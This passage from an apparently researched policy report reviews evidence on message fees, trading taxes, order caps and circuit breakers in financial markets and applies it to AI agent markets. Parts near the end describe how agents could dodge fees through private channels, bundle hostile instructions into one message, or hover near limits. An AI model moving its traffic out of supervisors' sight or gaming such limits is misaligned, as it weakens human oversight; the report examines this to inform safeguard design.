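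Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, using data from two months before and two months after the fee began. Spreads did not change significantly compared with the other countries, but the value of the orders waiting in the book fell by 20 percent at the best buying and selling prices, and by 30 percent across the five best prices on each side.

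These percentages appear to be calculated relative to the average for the foreign shares. Relative to the Italian shares' own starting level, the estimated falls are about 16 and 22 percent, which are still substantial.

Orders further from the best price were affected most, probably because they seldom lead to a trade, so a trader who places many of them will have a high order-to-trade ratio. But these orders absorb a large sale once it has used up the best-priced orders. In the earlier order book example, they are the orders for 500 shares at $9.99 and 2,000 at $9.90.

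Friederich and Payne found that prices moved about 45 percent further over a run of about ten trades than they had before the fee. At least some of the missing orders must therefore have been real liquidity, because removing fake orders, as Consob feared these were, should have done little harm to genuine traders. Orders also became scarcer across the Italian exchange and its electronic competitors combined, so the liquidity had not simply moved to those competitors.

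Consob found that the average number of orders per trade fell sharply after the fee. But Friederich and Payne found that, after adjusting for volatility, updates to the five best prices in Italian shares rose slightly, though by less than in the other countries, a difference of about 12 percent. Both findings could be right if most of the missing orders had been further from the best prices, or if a few extreme firms had pushed up Consob's average. Without knowing which, it is hard to say how much traffic the fee removed.

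The American exchange Direct Edge reported similar problems with its own scheme. In June 2012, it began penalising firms that averaged more than 100 messages per trade over a month, and it dropped the scheme after three months. It told the US regulator that the penalty may have discouraged useful orders, such as offers at several prices in rarely traded shares. Direct Edge had a commercial reason to keep its busiest customers happy, but its explanation fits the Italian results.

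### How far do the Italian studies disagree?

Capelle-Blancard, who studied the message fee along with the Italian transaction tax, concluded that the fee had no meaningful effect on liquidity. This seems to contradict Friederich and Payne, but neither study found a significant change in spreads.

Accounts of the disagreement sometimes rely on the 2012 pilot study, in which Friederich and Payne found that spreads on Italian shares rose by about 7 percent relative to shares elsewhere. But the pilot had only three weeks of data after the fee began, and it compared Italian companies of many sizes with some of the largest companies in Europe. The effect disappeared when Friederich and Payne used more data and a better-matched comparison group.

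The main disagreement is about how easily large orders move the price. Capelle-Blancard used daily data, which do not show how many orders are waiting in the book. His closest measure was the value of trading for each 1 percent change in price, which averaged about €85 million for large Italian companies over the three years of his study. He estimated that the message fee reduced this figure by €16 million. The estimate was not statistically significant, but its margin of error ranges from a fall of €39 million to a rise of €7 million.

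His result is therefore compatible with both no effect and a large one. If prices move 45 percent further for a given amount of trading, the value of trading needed to move them by 1 percent falls by 31 percent, or about €26 million, which is well within his margin of error.

The studies also cover different periods. Capelle-Blancard found that the value of trading in large companies fell when he looked only at the four months around the fee's introduction, as Friederich and Payne had done, but that the effect faded over longer periods. Friederich and Payne's results did not change when they extended their data to four months after the fee. A longer period shows whether an effect lasts, but it also includes more of the disruption from the European debt crisis.

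Capelle-Blancard found that the value of trading in shares of small and medium-sized Italian companies fell by about 24 percent. The proportion of available shares changing hands did not fall significantly, so lower share prices may explain much of the drop.

The two studies conflict mostly because they measured different things. Friederich and Payne's data are much better suited to detecting a thinner order book, so their finding is the stronger evidence of short-term harm. Neither study establishes whether the harm lasted.

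### Oslo: a fee with broad exemptions

The Oslo Stock Exchange tried to charge for wasteful messages but not useful ones. It did not count orders that stayed unchanged in the book for more than a second, nor changes that improved an order's price or volume (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018, *Throttling hyperactive robots*).

Suppose a market maker offers to buy at 100.00 kroner and sell at 100.10, then raises both prices after good news adds 0.05 kroner to the share's value. The higher buying price is better for other traders, so that change doesn't count. The higher selling price is worse for them, so that change counts if the old price had been in place for less than a second. At most half of the market maker's changes count, and in a quiet market perhaps none do.

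The Oslo exchange also made it harder for firms to cheat by making many tiny trades to lower their order-to-trade ratio. It did not count filled orders worth less than 500 kroner as trades. Some exchanges had raised the risk of this kind of cheating when the European Union was considering similar rules.

Jørgensen and colleagues used data from May and September 2012 to compare shares that had attracted many orders per trade with shares that had not. The ratio of orders to trades fell by about 11 more in the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They found no significant effects on spreads, volatility or the value of orders at the best prices, and no deterioration compared with competing exchanges.

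They conclude that the fee worked without harming the market, and they credit its design. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule out the kind of harm seen in Italy. In the version of their test with the most adjustments, the value of orders at the best prices fell by about 48,000 kroner relative to the comparison group, from a typical level of around 280,000. That drop of about 17 percent is close to the Italian one, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about half to a rise of nearly a fifth. Their estimate for spreads is more precise and makes a large increase unlikely.

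### Did anyone in Oslo need to change?

Another explanation for the lack of harm is that the fee affected almost nobody. The exchange told Jørgensen and colleagues that no trader had yet paid it. That could mean every heavy user had adapted, as the Italian firms apparently did, or that few had been at risk of paying.

Almost all of the decline in messages per trade came before the exchange announced the fee. The market-wide average was 24.4 in autumn 2011, 17.3 in the first five months of 2012 and 16.7 in autumn 2012.

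Jørgensen and colleagues argue that individual traders did react. In May 2012, 64 of their 2,375 pairings of an exchange member with a share had more than 50 messages per trade. By September, the ratio had fallen by an average of 36 percent in those 64 pairings and risen by an average of 54 percent in the others.

This pattern would be likely even without a fee. A trader whose ratio is unusually high or low in one month will probably have a less extreme one later, an effect called regression to the mean. This could also explain why traders with high ratios in the first half of September had slightly lower ones in the second half. A better test would check whether high ratios fell by more than they had between similar months in earlier years.

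The figures also include messages that the exchange exempted. A market maker with 100 messages per trade might have been well below the limit of 70 once those were excluded. Researchers could apply the exchange's rules to the orders from May 2012 and calculate how many traders would have had to pay. Jørgensen and colleagues did not do this, so they could not show how much the fee required anyone to change.

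Even if the fee did change behaviour, the exemptions may not explain why the results in Oslo and Italy differed. The Oslo exchange chose its own rules, while the Italian one acted under pressure from a regulator. Oslo also counted messages over a month, so a firm could offset a burst on one day by sending fewer on others. The fairest test would be to introduce the same fee with and without exemptions, but no exchange in these studies did that.

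### What exemptions can achieve

Exemptions let a fee depend on what a message does, so no one has to judge its purpose. The Canadian rules mainly protected formally designated market makers. High-frequency firms that did the same job without that status had to pay, and they seem to have supplied much of the liquidity that was lost. Oslo's exemptions depended on the order itself, so anyone who supplied liquidity could benefit.

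A firm can meet Oslo's one-second rule by waiting a little longer before cancelling an order. The wait is useful because it gives others a real chance to trade with the order. For AI agents, a comparable rule might exempt offers that stay open long enough for the other side to accept.

The exemption for better prices would be easier to abuse in an agent market. An agent could raise an offer for a hotel room from $100 to $120 one cent at a time, sending 2,000 messages that each improve on the last. Exchanges limit this by setting a minimum price step, and an agent market would need something similar.

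An exchange can also easily exempt the wrong messages. In 2012, Nasdaq proposed a fee that gave orders more weight the further they were from the best price. The Italian results suggest that such orders matter when someone has to sell a large amount, even though they rarely trade.

Every exemption also leaves some activity unrestrained. In Oslo, cancelling an order that had been in place for more than a second did not count. This exemption protects liquidity on ordinary days, but it also meant that market makers could withdraw most of their orders at no charge in a panic.

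### Would a message fee have prevented the Flash Crash?

None of these studies tests whether message fees make crashes rarer. Like the studies of transaction taxes, they cover too short a period to show it.

The Italian and Norwegian fees are a poor defence against the kind of trading seen in the 2010 Flash Crash because they charge for high order-to-trade ratios, and each completed trade lowers a trader's ratio. During the crash, high-frequency traders were rapidly selling contracts to one another. Under the Italian rules, every such trade would have allowed another 100 free orders. A fee on all messages, like Canada's, would have applied, but a million messages would have cost only $220.

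A message fee could make a crash worse by reducing the number of orders in the book beforehand. But many automated traders withdrew in 2010 when prices began to fall, and losing orders to a fee matters less if they would have disappeared in a panic anyway. To test whether they would, researchers would need to compare how many orders remain during sudden price falls with and without a fee.

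## Does taxed activity stop or move elsewhere?

Some taxed activity stops and some moves elsewhere. How much moves depends mainly on how easily people can get the same result without paying the tax. When Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, much of it moved to London, and when it taxed bond trading, traders switched to untaxed contracts at home. France and Italy tax trades in their companies' shares wherever those trades take place, and there is little sign that trading in them moved abroad.

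Investors can respond to a tax on buying shares in four ways. They can stop trading, trade the same shares on another venue or in another country, or switch to an untaxed product, such as a derivative. They can also change the timing or size of their trades, for instance by buying before the tax starts. Each response reduces taxed trading, but only stopping is sure to reduce trading overall.

### How trading left Stockholm

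Sweden taxed share trades made through Swedish brokers, so a foreign investor could avoid the tax by buying Ericsson shares through a broker in London. In *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, Umlauf (1993) found that a large proportion of trading moved to London after Sweden doubled the tax in 1986 to 2 percent, split between buyer and seller.

*International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) reports that Stockholm's share of trading in the average large Swedish company fell from 61 percent in 1988 to 52 percent in 1991, with nearly all the rest taking place in London. For Ericsson, the most actively traded company, Stockholm's share was 27 percent in 1988. By 1992, after the repeal, Stockholm's share had recovered to 56 percent for the average company and 41 percent for Ericsson. But there are no comparable figures from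 before the tax began, so it is unclear how much of the London trading would have taken place there without the tax.

Foreign investors found it easiest to move their trading elsewhere. In Campbell and Froot's data, large American institutions paid an average of 1.36 percent in tax in 1987 for buying and then selling Swedish shares. By 1990 they paid only 0.26 percent, although the legal rate was still 2 percent. Their trading in Swedish shares hardly changed, so the tax affected the location of their trading much more than the amount. The shift took years, so a study of the first few months would have missed most of it.

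Swedish investors had to set up a home or company abroad to escape the tax, and Sweden charged them three times the normal tax on money they moved out. Campbell and Froot conclude that Swedes were more likely to stop trading. In 1988 Stockholm had 61 percent of trading in all the shares, but only 47 percent of trading in those that foreigners could own.

### A small tax on bonds

In January 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds, short-term government debt and their derivatives. The tax for buying and later selling a long-term bond was only 0.03 percent, but in the first week bond trading was about 85 percent below its average in the summer of 1987, and trading in futures on bonds and bills was 98 percent below. Much of the fall in futures came before the tax started, probably because traders expected the market to become illiquid. Barr and Sellin report in *Throwing sand in the gears* that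 annual turnover in the money market fell from about 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989. One of Sweden's two options exchanges closed.

Little of this trading went abroad, because investors had cheaper ways to avoid the tax at home. They bought variable-rate notes, which they could trade with one another without a broker. They replaced futures with forward-rate agreements, private contracts that fix an interest rate in advance. By mid-1989, these agreements even had the same expiry dates as the futures. The finance ministry had expected the bond tax to raise 1.5 billion kronor a year, but it raised about 50 million.

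The tax rate on bonds was less than a sixtieth of the rate on shares, yet the bond tax had a larger effect on local trading. Even a tiny fee can therefore drive activity away if a nearly identical alternative costs less.

Sweden abolished the bond tax in April 1990, halved the tax on shares in January 1991 and ended it that December. Campbell and Froot cite disappointing revenue and fears that the bond tax had made government borrowing more expensive as reasons. Barr and Sellin add that the government worried about small investors and smaller companies, and wanted Swedish markets to compete in an integrated Europe. The money market recovered strongly after the repeal.

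### Taxing the share instead of the broker

Britain taxes the registration of a share's new owner, so a New Yorker who wants to become the legal owner of a British share has to pay 0.5 percent, even through a foreign broker. The American institutions that avoided most of the Swedish tax paid close to the full British rate.

Investors could still avoid registration in some cases. A bank can hold British shares and issue depositary receipts, certificates that investors trade while the bank remains the registered owner. Britain discourages this by charging 1.5 percent when shares enter such a scheme, but the receipts still accounted for 16 percent of trading in British shares in late 1992. Investors can also use derivatives or trade less often. Based on earlier studies of how investors respond to costs, Campbell and Froot estimate that the tax had cut trading by more than half.

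Capelle-Blancard explains that the French and Italian taxes also depend on the nationality of the company that issued the share. That nationality stays the same whichever exchange investors use. Tax authorities still have to find out about foreign trades, but by 2012 they had electronic records. *Dodging Robin Hood* (Coelho, 2014) reports that they also had agreements under which European trading venues shared information.

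To test whether trading moved abroad, Coelho compared trading of French shares in Paris with trading of their American depositary receipts, which remained untaxed until four months after the French tax began. If traders had switched to the receipts, Paris trading should have fallen relative to receipt trading. The relative fall was about 14 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 35 percent to a rise of 13 percent. The test showed no clear migration but could not rule out a moderate amount.

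### Coelho's estimates

Coelho separated the responses by comparing the two countries. France taxed all share purchases at the same rate, while Italy taxed privately arranged dealer trades at almost twice the rate for trades on exchanges. She assumed that French and Italian traders would otherwise respond alike, so she could attribute some of the differences to Italy's rates.

In France, trading on the exchange fell by 24 percent in the first month. About 18 percentage points of that drop lasted, and the other 6 were trades that investors had made early to avoid the tax. Off-exchange trading fell by 45 percent but had recovered by September, which suggests that investors had only changed when they traded. In Italy, off-exchange trading fell by 85 percent and stayed low, while trading on the exchange showed no clear change.

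Coelho expressed each response as an elasticity, the percentage fall in trading for each 1 percent added to its cost. She assumed a trade normally costs 3 percent of the share's value, so a 0.2 percent tax adds about 6.7 percent to the cost.

| Response | Fall in trading per 1% of added cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary investors trade less often | 3.25% |
| High-frequency traders trade less | 135% |
| Investors on exchanges trade before the deadline | 0.9% |
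| Off-exchange investors trade before the deadline | 6.75% |
| Off-exchange traders move to an exchange | 13.5% to 25.5% |
| Share traders switch to derivatives | 7.7% |

For the moves to exchanges and derivatives, the added cost is the difference in tax between the two options.

Coelho also found that nearly 80 percent of the fall in French trading came from fewer trades, with little change in their average size. The tax was a percentage of the value, so combining two purchases into one would not have reduced the tax.

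The estimate for derivatives is indirect because Coelho could not observe the most likely substitute, private contracts that pay out the change in a share's price. When newspapers reported in June 2013 that Italy would delay its tax on derivatives, share trading fell 20.6 percent, and she inferred that traders had switched to these contracts. She found no significant change in share trading when the derivatives tax began in September, but Capelle-Blancard found that trading in large companies' shares rose.

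### Where the Italian trades went

Capelle-Blancard's figures for each type of venue suggest that most of the missing off-exchange trades did not move to exchanges.

| Where Italian shares traded | Year before the tax | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian exchange's order book | €424 billion | €458 billion | +8% |
| Other public order books | €96 billion | €113 billion | +18% |
| Hidden order books and trades reported outside order books | €95 billion | €154 billion | +61% |
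| Private trades between dealers and clients | €445 billion | €88 billion | −80% |
| All venues | €1,060 billion | €814 billion | −23% |

Private trading fell by €357 billion and trading on the other venues rose by €109 billion, so at most 31 percent of the lost trading moved to those venues. The real share was probably closer to a fifth, because trading in German shares on similar venues also grew, by 5 to 10 percent. The rest may have stopped or switched to derivatives, which these figures do not include.

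This casts doubt on Coelho's very high estimate for high-frequency traders. She assumed that all the lost private trading had moved to the exchange, which should have raised trading there by 42.5 percent. It didn't rise, so she concluded that an equal amount of the exchange's earlier trading must have disappeared, most of it high-frequency. If only a third of the private trading moved, her equations no longer imply any fall in high-frequency trading.

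Her estimate also implies that a 0.02 percent levy cut Italian high-frequency trading by 90 percent, from 40 percent of trading on the exchange to about 4 percent. But Capelle-Blancard cites a European regulator's finding that high-frequency trading's share was about a quarter in May 2013, two months after the levy began. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that a tiny fee would nearly eliminate fast automated activity.

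Some of the Italian migration may have been useful. Regulators can monitor trades on a public exchange more easily than private ones, and Italy taxed private trades more heavily partly to encourage traders to move to public exchanges. But the largest gain was in hidden order books and trades reported outside order books, which reveal less before a trade.

### Did traders leave Oslo?

Oslo's message fee applied only on the Oslo exchange and exempted many orders that help other traders. Traders could have sent their orders to Stockholm or to rival electronic venues such as Chi-X and BATS, although only about 50 companies listed in Oslo had much trading elsewhere.

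Jørgensen and colleagues found no sign that trading had moved away from Oslo. Spreads there narrowed slightly compared with those at the largest rival venue for each share, though the evidence for this was weak. By one of their estimates, trading in Oslo contributed 76.3 percent of the new information in prices in May 2012 and 75.6 percent in September, after the fee began.

The researchers did not report how trading volume shifted between venues, and they lacked complete records of orders sent to rival exchanges, so some messages could have moved without affecting the results. Traders also had little reason to leave, since none had paid the fee.

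### China's futures and Singapore

China imposed much harsher restrictions in 2015, after share prices crashed that summer. The Chinese futures exchange acted under intense social pressure, according to *Index Futures Trading Restrictions and Spot Market Quality*. According to Bloomberg's *China Just Killed the World's Biggest Stock-Index Futures Market*, the exchange began treating any position of more than 10 contracts in one index future as abnormal, when the previous limit was 600. It also raised the fee for closing a position on the same day from 0.0115 to 0.23 percent and required traders to deposit more money for each contract. Trading in futures on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell from 3.2 million contracts at the end of June to 27,899 on one day in September.

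Some traders turned to Singapore, where they could trade futures on a similar index, the FTSE China A50. China Daily (2015) reported that Chinese brokers were promoting these futures and that daily volume in Singapore had reached 281,000 contracts, more than ten times that of the CSI 300 futures. Even if all of this trading had come from China, it would have replaced only about 9 percent of the number of contracts lost. This comparison is rough because the contracts differ in size.

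Moving was difficult for Chinese investors. Gulf Times' *Chinese brokers shut out of own futures market try Singapore* notes that they could buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year and needed an account with a Hong Kong broker. Currency and commission costs were also higher.

Singapore's market was already growing before the restrictions. Mondo Visione's *SGX FTSE China A50 futures doubles volume* reports that turnover in the A50 futures and two related funds rose by 60 to 90 percent in an earlier month. FIA's *2019 shaping up to be big year for Chinese equity index futures* (2019) reports that Singapore kept growing rapidly in 2019 as China eased its restrictions and Chinese futures trading recovered. If Singapore's volume had come mainly from traders avoiding the restrictions, it should have fallen as they eased. The evidence suggests that some trading moved to Singapore, but that most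 of the lost trading did not. China changed the fee, the position limit and the deposits at about the same time, so the effect of the fee alone is unknown.

### A model of two markets

Frank Westerhoff and Roberto Dieci published a model in 2006 that shows how a tax on one market can make another less stable. Traders can choose either of two markets or stay out of both. In each market, they can follow trends or bet that the price will return to its true value. Trend followers push prices further in the direction they are already moving, while traders who bet on a return pull prices back toward true value.

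Traders regularly switch to options that have recently been more profitable after tax. The share of traders who choose an option with recent profit A is proportional to e^(βA), where β measures how strongly traders respond to profit.

Suppose all five options start equally attractive, and a tax halves the weight of each option it applies to. These made-up numbers cover only the immediate choice, before prices and profits change.

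| | Active in market A | Active in market B | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Tax on A only | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Tax on both | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When only market A is taxed, 15 percent of all traders leave it. Two-thirds of those who leave move to market B, and one-third stop trading. Market A has fewer traders than it would if both markets were taxed, so its authorities might think the one-sided tax was working better.

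In Westerhoff and Dieci's full model, taxing one of two markets makes its prices steadier but can make prices in the other more volatile, because some speculators move to the untaxed market. Taxing both markets makes both steadier. However, the model fixes how far an order moves the price, so new traders bring speculation without adding liquidity. In a real market, they might also make large orders easier to absorb, which could make the untaxed market steadier.

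Judging by the model, the authorities in the untaxed market might want to copy the tax. But they may also welcome the extra business, as London's brokers presumably did when Swedish trading moved there.

### When less traffic causes the same harm

Consider a made-up example in which a fee cuts traffic on a venue from 100 units to 70. Of the 30 units that disappear, 20 move elsewhere and 10 stop. Each unit on the original venue causes one unit of harm. If moved traffic is 1.5 times as harmful because nobody watches it, total harm is

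70 × 1 + 20 × 1.5 = 100

The venue records a 30 percent improvement, but total harm has not changed. The fee has also stopped ten units of activity, some of which may have been useful. If only 10 units had moved and 20 had stopped, the moved traffic would have to be three times as harmful to cancel out the benefit. If traffic moves somewhere with better monitoring, harm falls by more than the stopped messages alone account for.

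Migration can also hide a runaway loop. Suppose each message triggers an average of 1.2 more, and a fee drives 30 percent of those replies out of the venue. The operator counts 0.84 replies per message and expects the loop to die out. But if two-thirds of the missing replies move to a private channel and draw as many replies as those that stay, the true average is 1.08, so the loop can still grow.

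### How AI agents might avoid a fee

None of this has been tested with AI agents. The SWARM simulation taxed agents but gave them no untaxed venue to move to. Trading bots on blockchains can choose among chains with different fees, but the predictions below about AI agents in general are inferred from financial markets.

Private channels are probably the easiest way to avoid the fee. Two agents could meet in a supervised market and continue their negotiation over a direct connection. If setting one up costs $500 and the fee is a tenth of a cent per message, the connection pays for itself after 500,000 messages. An agent that books a hotel after forty messages would stay in the market, but one that sends a million offers a night would save money by leaving the first night. The fee would then drive away the heaviest users, whose traffic most needs supervision.

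Where an operator would move also depends on who collects the fee. If AI model providers charge it, operators can run open models on their own computers. If one country requires its data centres to charge it, operators can rent servers in another. Investors avoided the Swedish tax in a similar way, by choosing a different broker.

A fee would be harder to escape if it applied to something the agents needed, as Britain's does to legal ownership. For example, a hotel booking could be valid only if both sides had paid for the messages that led to it. But most brute-force offers never lead to a booking, so a fee collected at booking would miss them. The hotel could instead refuse messages from agents that hadn't paid. This would protect the hotel from spam, but two agents could still accept each other's unpaid messages, even if their conversation harmed someone else.

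Agents could also send fewer but larger messages. A flat fee per message is the same whether the message contains one offer or forty, so it encourages bundling, which the French percentage tax did not. Bundling might slow a runaway loop by reducing the number of rounds. But an attacker could put forty versions of a hostile instruction into one message and pay a single fee.

A fee that rises when traffic accelerates could add to the surge it was meant to stop. Investors in France brought trades forward to avoid a tax, and agents that expect a higher fee in ten seconds might similarly send their messages now. This is less likely if the increase takes effect without warning and agents cannot predict it.

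A fee on dealings between operators also encourages them to merge, because a company that runs the agents on both sides can avoid it. British investors could similarly avoid tax by holding shares through the same nominee, a firm that registers the shares in its own name. The nominee could transfer shares between clients without changing the registered owner, so Britain charged some nominees triple the usual tax when shares entered their accounts. If one company ran both the travellers' and the hotels' agents, it could stop a runaway loop quickly, but outsiders would see less of the traffic. A rate limit on each account has the opposite effect to a fee and encourages operators to split.

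## Do speed limits, delays and pauses work better than fees?

Speed limits, delays and pauses work better than fees against an agent that ignores cost, because they slow or stop it anyway. It is less clear that they make markets safer. There is little measurable evidence so far about the effect of caps on order rates, and a Canadian exchange's delay made trading more expensive across the country. A five-second pause seems to have ended the 2010 Flash Crash, but the threat of a much longer one seems to have sped up a fall in Chinese shares in 2016.

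### Caps on order flow

The European Union's MiFID II rules, in force since 2018, require each exchange to set its own limit on how many orders a member firm can send per second. Exchanges must also be able to slow the flow of orders when their systems risk running out of capacity.

In India, investors who write their own trading programs must register any that send more than ten orders a second to an exchange, according to the law firm Finsec Law Advisors. Brokers must reject orders above that rate from unregistered programs, as Kotak Neo's *NSE's New Retail Algo Trading Rules* explains. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) also bans programs from sending market orders, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). A program therefore has to name a price, although it can name a very low one.

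China applies extra supervision to high-frequency trading instead of capping it. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's program trading rules, in force since 7 July 2025, define high-frequency trading as one account submitting 300 or more orders and cancellations in a second, or 20,000 or more in a day.

| | European Union | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Each exchange sets its own | 10 orders a second per exchange | 300 orders and cancellations a second, or 20,000 a day |
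| Applies to | Each member firm | Retail investors' own programs | Each account |
| Above the threshold | The exchange delays or rejects orders | The broker rejects orders unless the program is registered | Extra reporting, closer supervision and possible fees |

A limit per second catches sudden bursts, while a daily count also catches a slow loop that runs for hours. An account sending 300 messages a second would pass China's daily threshold in 67 seconds. A program sending ten orders a second, India's limit, could send 225,000 in a 6.25-hour trading day, more than eleven times China's daily threshold.

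The Shanghai rules cover some forms of evasion. Institutions may not split a fund into several products to avoid scrutiny of abnormal trading. The exchange may also treat as abnormal any trading that repeatedly comes close to its limits, which would catch traders who behave like the "threshold dancers" in the SWARM simulation.

China also plans to combine these limits with fees. Xinhua's *China to draw "red line" on algorithmic trading* (2024) reported plans to charge for heavy message traffic and cancellations, with the stated aim of slowing trading. The Shanghai rules allow such charges, but the exchanges had not published the rates at the time of Simmons & Simmons' summary, *CSRC's New Rules on Programme Trading in China*.

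### Have the caps worked?

The number of high-frequency accounts in China fell by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2024, to just over 1,600, according to the regulator's figures in a Caixin Global timeline (2024). But the national rules took effect only in October 2024, and Shanghai's detailed rules in July 2025. Traders may have been preparing for the rules or may have left for other reasons. The number of accounts also doesn't measure whether prices became steadier.

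India's rules are too recent for a good test. The market regulator, SEBI, postponed them after brokers asked for more time (SEBI, 2025), and they have applied to all brokers only since 1 April 2026.

Some brokers may already be using the rules' exceptions too freely. Investors who write their own programs can run them on their own computers, while programs from outside suppliers must run on a broker's servers. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that the National Stock Exchange had warned brokers against classifying ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" to give them the direct access meant for programmers. Brokers must obtain a signed declaration from each such client or face a penalty of 5,000 rupees per client, capped at 100,000 rupees, or 20 clients.

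The case for caps is clearest when a program malfunctions. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, and Canada's fee of $0.00022 per message would have added about $880.

A cap of 300 orders a second would have limited Knight to 810,000 orders, about a fifth of the actual number. But Knight normally handled around a tenth of American share trading, so a cap that low could have blocked much of its legitimate business. Caps are easier to set for small users, whose normal traffic is far below what a malfunctioning program can send.

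### Why being first pays

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that exchanges reward tiny advantages in speed because they trade continuously and process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $10.02 when public news raises their value to $10.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, while nine equally fast rivals try to buy at the old price. The market maker's message arrives first only one time in ten. The other nine times, the market maker loses $80, so its average loss is $72. It has to widen its spread to recover the money, even though everyone learned the news at the same moment.

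A firm that is a millionth of a second faster than the others would win every race, so each firm has reason to spend money on speed even though the total prize stays the same. Budish and co-authors studied price differences between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same American share index. Faster trading cut the median duration of an opportunity to profit from these differences from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed.

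One proposal is to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for an interval such as a tenth of a second, then carry out all possible trades at a single price that balances supply and demand.

In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel before the auction. If it failed to, the nine rivals would have to outbid one another for its 1,000 shares, which would push the price towards $10.10. Most of the $80 would then stay with the market maker. Being 0.1 milliseconds faster would help only if the news arrived so close to the auction that only the faster firm could react in time. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, that would happen about 0.1 percent of the time.

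*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) examined messages sent to the London Stock Exchange and found about one race a minute for each large company's shares. These races accounted for roughly a fifth of trading. The paper estimated that removing them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17 percent, but it did not test whether batch auctions would achieve this.

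### Would batching stop a runaway loop?

Batch auctions held ten times a second would do little to stop a runaway loop. With one round of replies per auction, the earlier example loop, in which each message triggers 1.2 more, would reach its hundredth round in ten seconds. With auctions once a minute, it would take 100 minutes, giving people time to notice the growth and intervene.

Batching could also reduce the number of replies. A traveller's agent that receives four offers one by one might answer each, but if they arrive together, it can compare them and answer only the best. This might bring the average below one reply per message, depending on the agents, but none of the experiments with AI agents described earlier tested it.

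Delaying every message by the same amount still rewards speed, because whoever would have arrived first still does. Budish and co-authors add that a random delay encourages traders to send several copies of the same order, because each copy is another chance of a short wait. A random delay could therefore increase traffic instead of reducing it.

China has slowed access to its exchanges. On 31 July 2026, the Shanghai exchange closed the fast local connections that had supplied price data to traders with servers in its building. Yang Jian's *Exchange Access Rules Take Effect* (2026) reports a minimum round-trip delay of two milliseconds for both price data and orders. But Cailianshe's *After the Exchanges Closed Their Local Data Lines* (2026) says the dedicated lines for orders stayed open.

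According to both reports, the change is likely to hurt mainly a few extremely fast strategies. Cailianshe adds that wealthy firms can still gain an advantage by buying better connections and renting space near the exchange. Combined turnover in Shanghai and Shenzhen fell to 2.01 trillion yuan on 3 August and rose above 2.2 trillion the next day. A few days of turnover are weak evidence of the delay's effect, because trading varies daily for many other reasons.

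### Alpha's speed bump

Some exchanges delay only certain orders. On 21 September 2015, the Canadian exchange Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by a random one to three milliseconds. Traders could still place or cancel large "post-only" orders without delay, but they paid a higher fee to use them. These orders wait in the order book and never trade on arrival. For most stocks, the minimum size was 500 or 700 shares.

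*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) studied 232 large Canadian companies for six months before and six months after the Alpha exchange began delaying some orders. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 3,000 shares, and three exchanges, including Alpha, each display 1,000 at the best price. The fund's software sends an order to all three at once. The other two exchanges fill their orders immediately, but Alpha holds its order for at least a millisecond. In that time, fast market makers on Alpha see the purchases elsewhere and cancel their offers, so the fund has to pay more for its last 1,000 shares.

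Cancellations of this kind became much more common. Chen and colleagues looked at bursts of trading that used up all the orders at the best price across the exchanges. After the change, about two-thirds of the shares displayed on Alpha at the start of such a burst disappeared without being traded, up from 15 percent before. Institutional trading on Alpha fell by half.

Fast market makers on Alpha saw their losses from prices moving against them fall by 0.6 cents a share, and their earnings per share traded rose by more than a cent. On other exchanges, losses to such price moves grew by 0.3 cents because those exchanges received more of the large orders that market makers on Alpha were avoiding.

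Spreads across the Canadian market widened by around 0.2 cents, from an average of 3.47 cents before the change. The increase came entirely from shares whose prices were likely to move as soon as someone traded, where spreads widened by 0.3 to 0.45 cents. Large investors therefore lost from both cancelled offers on Alpha and higher trading costs elsewhere. Small investors who needed only a few hundred shares could still trade on Alpha with less risk of the offer disappearing.

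Besides adding a delay, Alpha changed its fees and lost a legal protection that stopped traders from bypassing its prices. To separate the effects of these changes from those of the delay, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with another Canadian exchange that had a similar fee structure but no delay. Fast market makers earned more on Alpha and slower ones did worse. Comparable American shares did not show the same changes, so a wider market trend is an unlikely explanation.

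Alpha's results are stronger evidence against selling exemptions from a delay than against delays in general. In an agent market, a similar rule might let hotels withdraw offers instantly while delaying travellers' acceptances. A hotel could then watch travellers book rooms elsewhere and withdraw its cheapest offers before their acceptances arrived.

### Pausing a falling market

During the Flash Crash, a circuit breaker stopped E-mini trading for five seconds when orders were about to push the price beyond a set range. Traders could still place orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match them, so buyers had time to return before the next sale.

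Prices recovered after the pause even though the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., which suggests that the pause interrupted the feedback between fast traders. But this was a single event, and prices might have recovered without a pause.

Pausing trading in one asset can make another harder to trade. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Many of these funds hold shares, and market makers use the prices of those shares to estimate a fund's value. When some of the shares stopped trading, the funds became harder to price. A pause in one part of an agent network could also leave other agents without information they need.

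### The magnet effect

Traders may rush to sell before a circuit breaker halts trading, and their sales can then trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and co-authors, models a market in which a price nearing the threshold is more likely to reach it than it would be without a circuit breaker.

One example comes from China in January 2016. The Shanghai Stock Exchange had added an index circuit breaker to its trading rules the month before. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 share index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would close the market for the rest of the day.

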